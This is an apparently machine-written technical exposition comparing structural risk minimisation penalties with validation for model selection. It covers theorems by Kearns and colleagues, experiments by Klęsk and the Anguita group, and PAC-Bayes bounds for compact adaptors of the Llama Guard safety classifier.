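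Increasing the description-length penalty for label changes by a quarter only made the selection worse. With 500 examples, the noisy classifier scored 1.25 × 0.97 ≈ 1.21 bits per example, compared with 1 bit for a constant classifier that was wrong half the time. The rule selected the constant classifier until the sample had almost 2,000 examples.

The best multiplier therefore depends on the sample size even when the task stays the same, which is a reason to set it from the data, as the calibration methods described earlier do. Kearns and colleagues tested only fixed multipliers.

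### How much worse validation can be

The closeness of validation to the better penalty rule was not specific to this task. Kearns and colleagues prove that if validation holds out a share g of the n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

risk of validation's choice with n examples ≤ risk of the other method's choice with (1 − g)n examples + a term of order √( ln(n/δ) / gn ).

The other method can be any rule that chooses from the same sequence of candidates, provided the complexity it selects never exceeds some fixed power of n. The proof is that when both methods use the same (1 − g)n training examples, the other method cannot do better than the best candidate, and validation comes within 2ε of that candidate. This covers SRM, so validation satisfies SRM's oracle inequality for the smaller training sample, with the extra term added.

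The theorem guarantees little at the sample sizes in the experiment. With 1,000 examples, 100 of them held out, and about 900 candidates, 2ε is 0.46.

Training on fewer examples usually raises the error only slightly. If a method's error falls in proportion to 1/√n, training on 90 per cent of the data raises an error of 0.100 to about 0.105. The increase is large when the error drops suddenly between (1 − g)n and n examples, a drop that Kearns and colleagues call a phase transition.

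Parity functions are an extreme case. A parity function checks whether the number of ones in a chosen set of binary inputs is odd. Suppose there are 950 random binary inputs, and the learner must find which ones are in the set. Each example gives one equation about the set. With 1,000 noise-free examples, the equations almost certainly determine the set, so the error is zero. With 900, at least 2⁵⁰ sets remain possible, and every wrong set gives the wrong label half the time. Holding out 10 per cent of 1,000 examples would therefore raise the error from zero to about one half. Holding out fewer examples makes such a sharp change in error between the reduced and full sample sizes less likely, but it increases the other term in the bound.

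### Two problems that no such penalty can both solve

Another theorem in the same paper covers every rule that scores candidates using only training error and d/n, with a score that increases in both, and selects the candidate with the lowest score. For every sample size n, there are two problems such that any rule of this kind has, on at least one of them, an expected risk that exceeds the best candidate's risk by at least a constant that does not depend on n. Validation can do well on both problems.

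With suitable percentages, the two problems are as follows.

- **Noise problem.** The true label is always −1, but 40 per cent of the training labels are wrong. The classes are those of the interval task. The best choice is d = 0, which makes no errors against the true labels. The training error starts at 0.40 and falls steadily as extra intervals fit the wrong labels, reaching zero at about 0.48n changes.
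- **Parity problem.** There is no noise. In 40 per cent of cases the input is a special point that every candidate labels correctly. In the other 60 per cent, the label is the parity of the first n/2 binary inputs. Class d contains the parity functions that use only the first d inputs. Below d = n/2, every candidate has a risk of 0.30 and a training error of at most about 0.30. At d = n/2, the 0.6n informative examples determine the right function, and both errors fall to zero.

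A rule that solves the parity problem must select some D of at least n/2, where the training error is zero, so D has a lower score than every smaller d. When the same rule is applied to the noise problem, the training error at D is again zero, so D has the same score as before. At small values of d, the training error is above 0.30 and therefore higher than in the parity problem, so the scores are at least as high as before. D therefore still has a lower score than all the small values of d, and the rule selects a classifier that fits a substantial part of the noise.

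Validation solves the noise problem because false intervals increase the error on held-out examples. It solves the parity problem if enough examples remain for training. Holding out 10 per cent of the data leaves 0.54n informative examples, which is enough to determine a function of n/2 inputs. Holding out more than a sixth leaves too few, and validation fails as well.

Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the two problems must be tuned to a particular n, and that the sudden drop in the error for parity functions may not be typical of real learning. The theorem is also consistent with SRM's oracle inequality, because the best candidate in the parity problem has a complexity of n/2, where the VC penalty exceeds 1 and the inequality gives no guarantee.

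### Does the theorem apply to norm penalties?

The rules in the theorem must give the same score to any two candidates with the same training error and the same d/n. A norm penalty can give them different scores because it also depends on the learned weights and the lengths of the inputs. The theorem therefore does not show that norm-based SRM must fail on one of the two problems.

However, using more information about the sample is not always enough. The Rademacher penalty measured with random labels depends on the actual inputs, so the theorem does not cover it either, but it still fails on the parity problem. At d = n/2, some parity function matches random labels on n/2 of the informative examples and on about half of the other 0.1n. Every function gets half of the random labels at the special point wrong. The lowest error on random labels is therefore at most about 0.25, and the penalty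 is at least 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.50. The candidate with d = 0 has a training error of 0.30 and no penalty, so SRM chooses it over the correct one.

The reasoning behind the theorem also applies to norms. Norm-based SRM uses only each candidate's training loss, its norm and the input radius. Among the three linear classifiers in the worked example, the one with norm 8 has the lowest risk if the true gaps are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16, as before, but the one with norm 32 has the lowest risk if every gap is 0.01. SRM with the full penalty selects norm 2 in both cases because the quantities it uses are the same, although held-out examples could distinguish the two cases.

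### How often does each method find the best class?

The theorems bound the excess risk of the selected classifier. Klęsk (2010), in *Probabilities of Discrepancy Between Minima of Cross-Validation, Vapnik Bounds and True Risks*, instead studies how likely a method is to select the class with the lowest true risk. The experiments are on regression, where the output is a number. The candidates are sums of 10 to 330 bell-shaped functions, grouped into 9 to 13 classes, and the samples have 250 or 500 examples.

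For cross-validation, Klęsk treats the unknown risk of each class as a normal variable centred on its cross-validation error, with a spread that depends on the sample size, the number of folds and the capacity of the class. The probability that the selected class is the best is then the probability that its variable is the smallest. This probability averaged between 23 and 33 per cent, which Klęsk describes as a minimum. The calculation treats the variables as independent, although all the classes are trained on the same data.

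The table gives the frequencies observed over 100 repetitions of each of eight experiments. A step is the distance from one class to the next in the sequence.

| Comparison | Same class | Within one step | Within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation and the true best class | 24–54% | 54–89% | 88–100% |
| SRM and cross-validation | 18–26% | 45–77% | 75–90% |

Cross-validation often missed the best class but usually chose one near it. The figures for choices within two steps of the best class are less impressive than they look, because that range can cover five of the nine classes.

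The SRM row measures agreement with cross-validation, which is itself often wrong, so it does not show how often SRM found the best class, and Klęsk gives no result for this. The calculation for cross-validation uses errors measured on held-out examples, whereas SRM has only the training error, which is biased downwards. Klęsk notes that SRM usually selects too simple a class when the sample is small, which is consistent with the underfitting of Vapnik's rule on the interval task. If agreement with cross-validation to within two steps is good enough, SRM saves most of the computation.

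Missing the best class may raise the risk only slightly. Validation is certain to find that class only if the error in each estimated risk is less than half the gap between the best class and the next best. If that gap is 0.01 and there are ten candidates, guaranteeing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 120,000 held-out examples by Hoeffding's inequality. Yet choosing the second-best class would raise the risk by only 0.01.

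### What both approaches assume

The guarantees for SRM and for validation both require bounded losses, or some other limit on the influence of any single example. SRM's list of classes must be fixed in advance, and so must the set of candidates for validation. If a practitioner trains new candidates in response to the validation errors and compares them on the same examples, M no longer counts every classifier that could have been compared.

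Above all, both approaches assume that future data resemble the sample. This assumption failed when the language model was moved from newspaper articles to Twitter. Seldin adds that if the examples are not independent, the average loss may approach the risk more slowly than the theorems state, or not at all. Using a classifier can also change the distribution. In Seldin's example, a system predicts congestion on a network link, and its predictions are no longer correct if the operator reroutes traffic in response to them. A random split of old data doesn't reveal such a change, because the held-out examples come from the same period as the training examples.

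Validation nevertheless requires weaker assumptions about the training data than SRM does. Its guarantee requires only that the held-out examples are independent and come from the distribution on which the classifier will be used. The training examples can come from anywhere. For example, a practitioner who needs a classifier for social media posts can train it on newspaper articles and validate it on 1,000 labelled posts. The validation guarantee then holds for posts, whereas SRM's penalty bounds the risk only on newspaper articles. When data arrive over time, Seldin suggests training on the earlier examples and validating on the later ones, which gives some indication of how much the data have already changed, but not of how they will change in future.

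## Comparisons on real data: penalty, validation and the best candidate

Kearns and colleagues could calculate every classifier's error exactly because they had invented the task. With real data, such as images or patient records, researchers have to use test examples to estimate how much worse the classifier chosen by each selection rule is than the best candidate.

### Regret against the best candidate

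The regret of a selection rule is the risk of the classifier it selects minus the lowest risk among the candidates. If the selected classifier has a risk of 0.20 and the best candidate has a risk of 0.17, the regret is 0.03. Regret is more informative than the error rate alone, because an error rate of 20 per cent may be the lowest available on one dataset but much higher than the lowest on another.

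Wainer and Cawley (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Resampling Procedures for Optimising SVM Hyperparameters*, call this quantity excess loss. Because it cannot be known on real data, they compare each method against five-fold cross-validation. This shows which of the two methods is better, but not how much better than both the best possible choice would be.

Most experiments estimate the lowest risk among the candidates by their lowest test error, which is too low on average. Suppose nine classifiers all have a risk of 0.17 and we test them on 196 examples. Each test error has a standard deviation of 0.027. If the nine errors varied independently, the lowest would be about 0.13 on average, so every selection rule would appear to have a regret of about 0.04 although all the choices are equally good. Real candidates share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller. With 33,396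 test examples, the apparent regret would be only 0.003 even if the errors were independent. This bias adds the same amount to the regret of every rule tested on the same examples, so it doesn't change the difference between two rules.

### Selection from very few examples

A penalty should have its best chance of beating validation when there are very few training examples. Holding some out leaves even fewer to train on, and validation errors are too coarse to separate good candidates. For example, if the candidates have error rates near 1 per cent, cross-validation on 50 examples finds an average of about half a mistake per candidate. Many candidates therefore tie at zero mistakes, and the choice between them depends on the tie-breaking rule. But a penalty can also choose badly with so few examples.

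If two penalties select from the same candidates, the regret of the worse one is at least the difference between their test errors. Anguita and colleagues made such a comparison in 2011 between maximal discrepancy and the Rademacher penalty, the two penalties computed by retraining on altered labels. One of their datasets, DaimlerChrysler, has 9,800 greyscale images, some of which show pedestrians. The table gives the percentage test error of the classifier that maximal discrepancy selects when the data are split into the usual random halves or into halves matched to be as similar as possible.

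| Training images | Random halves | Matched halves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 28.6 |
| 20 | 29.8 | 29.5 |
| 40 | 27.2 | 22.2 |
| 60 | 27.3 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.7 | 20.7 |

With random halves, the error was no lower at 100 images than at 10. Selection with matched halves found much better candidates at 100 images, so the candidates did improve with more data. The average regret with random halves at 100 images was therefore at least 5 percentage points. Matching the halves makes the penalty smaller, so the usual penalty probably kept the weight norm too low, the same underfitting that Vapnik's rule showed on the interval task. At 10 images, however, the smaller penalty did worse by 3.7 points.

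The Rademacher penalty gave similar results: 24.6 per cent at 100 images with its usual random labels and 20.6 per cent with matched halves. The zeros and ones of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are easy to separate. All four versions had errors between 0.4 and 0.6 per cent on them at 100 images, so there was little regret to measure.

### When the list of candidates is poor

Error rates from different experiments can differ because of the candidates rather than the selection rule. Anguita, Ghio and colleagues, in *The Impact of Unlabeled Patterns in Rademacher Complexity Theory for Kernel Classifiers*, also used the zeros and ones, with norm limits between 0.000001 and 1. With 100 labelled images, selection with the Rademacher penalty gave an average test error of 5.36 per cent, about nine times the 0.6 per cent in the comparison above. The experiments differ in several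 ways, including the method of approximate minimisation, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. But if no classifier with a norm of at most 1 does much better on this task, validation on the same candidates would also have given an error near 5 per cent, and both rules would have had a regret near zero.

The bounds in this experiment were far above the test errors. At 100 labelled images the bound was 66.1 per cent, and at 400 it was 34.9 per cent, compared with a test error of 1.93 per cent.

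The same paper shows how to improve the list without using more labels. A norm ball is centred on the zero vector, but SRM allows any centre fixed independently of the labelled sample. Anguita and colleagues divided some unlabelled images into two clusters, trained a classifier to tell the clusters apart, and used its weight vector ŵ as the centre. The classes are then

‖w − ŵ‖ ≤ ρ

for a range of radii ρ. (Nothing says which cluster contains the ones, so they tried both ŵ and −ŵ.) If ŵ is already close to a good classifier, a small ball is enough and the penalty is small. With 70 labelled images and 30 unlabelled ones, the test error was 1.63 per cent, against 5.36 per cent for the ordinary balls. The bound fell from 74 to 27 per cent. Part of the improvement must come from better candidates, since a small ball around ŵ contains classifiers that a small ball around zero does not. The paper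 notes that MNIST favours this method, because its classes form clear clusters. Where the classes overlap heavily, the clusters may have little to do with the labels.

### Earlier and later tests

None of these experiments compared a penalty with validation. An earlier study from the same group, *Theoretical and Practical Model Selection Methods for Support Vector Classifiers* by Anguita, Boni and colleagues, did so on standard benchmarks and favoured cross-validation. According to Wainer and Cawley, k-fold cross-validation had the lowest average excess loss over the 13 datasets, followed by the bootstrap (which trains on examples drawn with replacement and tests on the rest), leave-one-out and a single 70/30 split. The cross-validation procedures also did better than maximal discrepancy. The later comparison on 110 datasets, described with the radius–margin bound, favoured cross-validation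 too.

Papers from 2012 again studied small samples with many dimensions. In *Rademacher Complexity and Structural Risk Minimization*, Oneto, Anguita and colleagues (2012) combined both penalties with a trimmed hinge loss. They report that this selected better classifiers on human gene-expression data than other penalties or validation methods did, which agrees with the result Anguita and colleagues reported on microarray data that year. The first result for the trimmed hinge loss supports a narrower conclusion, because Anguita and colleagues compared that loss only with penalties that use the soft loss.

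These results may differ from those on the 13 benchmarks because the method improved, because the data changed, or both. All the favourable results come from one group at the University of Genoa, and most use gene expression data, so an independent test on such data would be especially useful.

Saving computation is not a reason to prefer a measured penalty to cross-validation. Wainer and Cawley compared 15 resampling methods on 121 datasets and concluded that two folds are enough to select a support vector machine when there are 1,000 or more examples, and three folds when there are fewer. For ten settings, two-fold cross-validation takes 20 trainings on half of the data and one final training, compared with the 310 minimisations for maximal discrepancy.

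### A penalty counted in bits

Lamb and colleagues reported test results for all three choices: by penalty, by validation and by the lowest test error. Their penalty, however, is not a norm but the compressed length described earlier, in bits. (Nakai and colleagues did test norms in 2026, but measured regret by the gap on altered images, not by the error on ordinary ones.)

Each safety judge consists of a fixed large model and an adaptor, a small set of trained numbers that adjusts the model. The large model adds nothing to the penalty because it does not depend on the training examples.

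In LoRA-GT, the most compact adaptor in the study, each layer of the model has one, two or four trained numbers. After training, the method rounds each number to one of a few levels. With two bits per number, the levels are −1, 0 and 1, multiplied by a scale that all layers share. For a model with 32 layers and one number per layer, the numbers take 64 bits and the scale takes 16, for a total of 80 bits. The complete description also includes a random seed and a few bits for the chosen options.

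Multiplying all the trained numbers by ten makes the norm ten times larger but doesn't change this penalty, because the rounded levels stay the same and the scale still takes 16 bits. Storing the same numbers more precisely makes the description longer, and so increases the penalty, but hardly changes the norm.

The bound is of the PAC-Bayes type. Let p̂ be the training error, p the risk and b the number of bits, including those that record the length of the description. With probability at least 1 − δ,

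p̂ ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)) ≤ ( b ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ) ) / n.

The left side measures the distance between the training error and the risk. The guarantee is the largest p that satisfies the inequality, which the paper computes by an equivalent minimisation. Recording the length raises an 80-bit description to 91 bits. With a training error of 0.18 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is then about 0.37 for 792 examples and 0.19 for 300,567. Choosing the candidate with the lowest guarantee is a form of SRM in which each candidate's description length sets its share of δ.

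### Nine versions of one judge

Lamb and colleagues trained LoRA-GT adaptors for the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, a safety model. They used one, two or four numbers per layer and stored each adaptor at two, three or four bits per number, which gave nine candidates per dataset. They trained on all the examples when selecting by the bound, but for validation they trained on 90 per cent and chose the candidate with the lowest error on the rest. The table gives the test risk of each choice.

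| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Lowest bound | Lowest validation error | Lowest test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 196 | 0.204 | 0.168 | 0.153 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 336 | 0.164 | 0.170 | 0.164 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 1,925 | 0.287 | 0.284 | 0.268 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 33,396 | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.213 |
| Mean | | | 0.217 | 0.209 | 0.200 |

The mean regret is about 0.018 for the bound and 0.010 for validation. The classifier chosen with the bound matched the lowest test error on two datasets, and the one chosen by validation did so on none.

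The difference between the means comes entirely from Egida. On the other three datasets, the means are 0.221 for the bound and 0.223 for validation. On Egida's 196 test examples, the bound's choice made 40 mistakes, validation's made 33 and the best candidate made 30. If only validation's choice was right on 14 examples and only the bound's was right on 7, 21 fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Every configuration used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the errors would vary if training were repeated. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that either rule is more accurate.

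The bound did, however, select more complex adaptors as the data grew, as SRM is meant to. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the adaptors it selected used 2, 3, 12 and 16 bits per layer for the trained numbers. Validation selected adaptors with 16, 12, 16 and 12 bits, with no such trend. On Egida, though, the bound may have favoured simplicity too much.

Validation's regret can come from choosing the wrong settings, from training on fewer examples, or both. On BeaverTails, for instance, its regret of 0.002 could come from either. A practitioner can often reduce the regret from training on fewer examples by retraining with the chosen settings on all the data, as is usual after cross-validation. The comparison did not include this step.

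### Which choice has the better guarantee

Lamb and colleagues also computed the PAC-Bayes bound for the adaptors that validation selected. If both rules choose from the same trained adaptors, the adaptor selected for its low bound cannot have a higher bound than the one selected by validation. Here the validation candidates were trained separately, but the pattern is the same. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper.

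| Dataset | PAC-Bayes bound, choice by bound | PAC-Bayes bound, choice by validation | Held-out bound, choice by validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 0.394 | 0.568 | 0.35 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.297 | 0.366 | 0.31 |
| Aegis | 0.316 | 0.326 | 0.31 |
| BeaverTails | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.22 |

But someone who has held out data doesn't need a PAC-Bayes bound. Hoeffding's inequality for nine candidates bounds the risk by the validation error plus √(ln(9/0.05)/2v), where v is the number of held-out examples. The last column is a rough calculation of this bound, taking v as a tenth of the number of training examples and assuming that the validation error equals the test risk. The advantage of 0.17 on Egida then becomes a disadvantage of about 0.04. On the other datasets the two methods differ by little more than 0.01.

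This agrees with the paper's separate test of different held-out shares. When the held-out share was small, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter by up to 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation, nearly as much as on Egida. The held-out bound became the tighter of the two at a share of around 10 per cent on both datasets, and at around 1 per cent on Aegis. These shares correspond to about 80, 130 and 290 examples, so the number of labels a practitioner can spare matters more than the percentage.

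### Adaptors outside the nine

The regrets above compare each choice only with the other LoRA-GT adaptors. Lamb and colleagues also trained ordinary LoRA adaptors, which have many more trained parameters and take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe on BeaverTails. The bounds for these adaptors are vacuous on every dataset and for every model, so a rule that selects the lowest bound would never choose one of them.

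The best LoRA adaptors were nevertheless more accurate. For the same one-billion-parameter model, they had test risks of 0.112 on Egida, 0.110 on OpenAI Moderation, 0.118 on Aegis and 0.146 on BeaverTails, a mean of about 0.12, compared with 0.217 for the adaptors that the bound selected. If these had been among the candidates, the bound's mean regret would have been almost 0.10 instead of 0.018. The LoRA figures are again the lowest test errors of several versions, which makes them optimistic, but by far too little to explain the difference. This model is the least favourable case for LoRA-GT. For the other four models in the main experiments, the compact adaptors selected by the bound had test risks 0.02 to 0.09 higher than the best LoRA adaptors.

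The paper doesn't report validation selection over the longer list. On Aegis, validation would almost certainly have selected LoRA, because a tenth of the training data is about 2,900 examples and a difference in risk of 0.17 is more than ten times the sampling error. If the LoRA adaptor's validation error was close to its test risk, the held-out bound would be about 0.15, less than half the PAC-Bayes bound of 0.316 for the candidate it selects. On Egida, with only 79 held-out examples, validation could more easily have missed the better adaptor.
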